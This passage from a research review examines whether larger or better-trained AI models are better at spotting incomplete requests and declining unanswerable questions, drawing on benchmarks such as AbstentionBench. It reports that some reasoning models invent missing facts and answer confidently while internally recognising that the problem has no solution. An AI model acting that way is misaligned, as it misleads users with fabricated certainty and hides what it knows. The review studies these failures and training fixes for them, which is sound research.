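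The correlation depends largely on the models at the two ends of the table. Among the models scoring between 52% and 58%, the two better ones needed slightly more corrections than the two GLM models. Seven models are also too few to establish how consistent the relationship is.

A larger problem is that users correct ordinary coding mistakes as well as misunderstandings, so an agent that writes fewer bugs needs fewer corrections even if it is no better at working out what users want. In the published figures, dividing each model's corrections by its share of failed runs gives between 3.2 and 3.8 for all seven models, with no clear trend from weak to strong. Corrections therefore fell roughly in proportion to failures. This could happen if both reflected general reliability, but also if misunderstandings caused most failures, so the ratio doesn't settle the question.

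*SWE-Together* has no version in which the same agents receive every requirement at the start, so it can't show whether stronger models lose less when instructions arrive gradually. *SWE-INTERACT* has one, and its two strongest models succeeded about half as often with gradual instructions as they did with every requirement at the start. *SWE-Together* also selected sessions with clear goals, so it has few ambiguous or open-ended tasks, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. Its result is strong evidence that better models need less correcting in ordinary coding work, but weaker evidence that this holds for requests the user has barely thought through.

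### Scale, reasoning and unanswerable questions

Questions that a model should decline to answer provide a simpler test, because they involve no long task. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that have no proper answer as written. One example is how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, when the dog's weight isn't given. A model counts as abstaining if it asks for the weight, says that it can't know, or otherwise avoids a definite answer.

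To create further examples, the researchers took mathematics and science problems and deleted everything before the final question. They then measured recall, which is how often the model abstained when it should have. A small Llama model judged the replies and agreed with human labels on 88% of a test sample.

Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Recall averaged over the question sets was almost the same for Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Large commercial models tended to rank well, but not far above much smaller ones. Models that were more accurate on answerable questions didn't reliably abstain better either. They abstained less on questions whose answers had changed since the models' training, but more on mathematics problems with missing information. Those mathematics problems are more like underspecified tasks, so the benchmark's overall finding about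 scale may understate how much capability helps with such tasks.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they came from and found that training for reasoning reduced abstention by an average of 24%, including in mathematics and science. Some reasoning models expressed doubt while reasoning but still gave a definite answer, often after inventing the missing fact. Letting models reason for longer raised accuracy but generally lowered abstention further. A carefully written system prompt helped, though the researchers doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness.

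In *Gaia2*, by contrast, more reasoning raised the score of a stronger model, GPT-5, on ambiguous phone tasks. The simplest explanation is that more reasoning helps when a model has been trained to handle the uncertainties it finds. But the tests also differ in many other ways, and the reasoning models in the abstention study were open models from early 2025, so its result doesn't establish a general rule about reasoning.

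In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) retested newer open models and found a similar pattern. They compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The test used 500 questions from AbstentionBench and 500 from QuestBench, whose unanswerable problems are school mathematics questions with one quantity removed. In the prompt for the reasoning models, they warned that information might be missing and told the models to abstain if it was.

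Even with that warning, every reasoning model was worse at abstaining than at answering. The ordinary versions were better at abstaining overall, but in only four of the six pairs. The models needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to identify what was missing, but then often kept trying to solve the problem. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also concludes that reasoning models internally recognise when a problem has no solution but often don't tell the user.

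Tsvilodub and colleagues then trained four of the smaller reasoning models with a reward for correct answers and correct abstentions, and a penalty for reasoning that continued after the model had established whether anything was missing. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average, the reasoning became 44% shorter, and the models largely kept their ability to answer. This directly shows that targeted training can improve the skill in models without increasing their size. The training questions came from the same two benchmarks as the test questions, so the gain is a poor guide to how well the skill would transfer.

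No retest on the full benchmark has shown whether the latest frontier models still have this weakness. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which tests models on questions about images and documents, reports limited abstention in frontier models and a trade-off between abstention and accuracy. Abstaining is also only part of what an agent needs to do. An agent that says the request is incomplete and stops avoids a wrong answer but doesn't produce the slides for the head of finance.

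### Separating capability from targeted training

Comparisons between versions of a model can't easily show why the newer one improved, because different causes would produce the same test scores. When GPT-5.5 finds more of the gaps in HiL-Bench than GPT-5.4, for example, its developer may have made it generally more capable, trained it on conversations with missing information, or done both.

To separate them, outsiders would need to know how much of each version's training involved incomplete or changing requests. The benchmark studies tested finished commercial models, and their results don't include this information. Copies of a model saved at different stages of training would be even more useful, because researchers could test what each stage added.

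Kirichenko and colleagues tested such copies of Tülu 3, an openly released series of models that starts from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Its developers trained it first on example replies, then on human preferences between replies, and finally with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Together, these stages improved accuracy and abstention in general, but helped little on questions with missing context. The reinforcement learning stage lowered abstention.

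Here the model became better at answering questions but not much better at recognising incomplete ones, as the targeted-training explanation predicts. The result fits the concern that a model rewarded only on solvable problems learns to always give an answer. However, the result comes from one small model, and commercial developers may train on quite different mixtures of problems.

Experiments that trained models to ask questions, including HiL-Bench's, found that small and medium-sized models improved when their training included tasks with missing information. They don't show that a much larger model needs the same practice. Testing that would mean training models of several sizes on the same complete tasks, adding incomplete and changing tasks for half of the models, and checking whether the benefit of the added tasks shrinks as model size increases.
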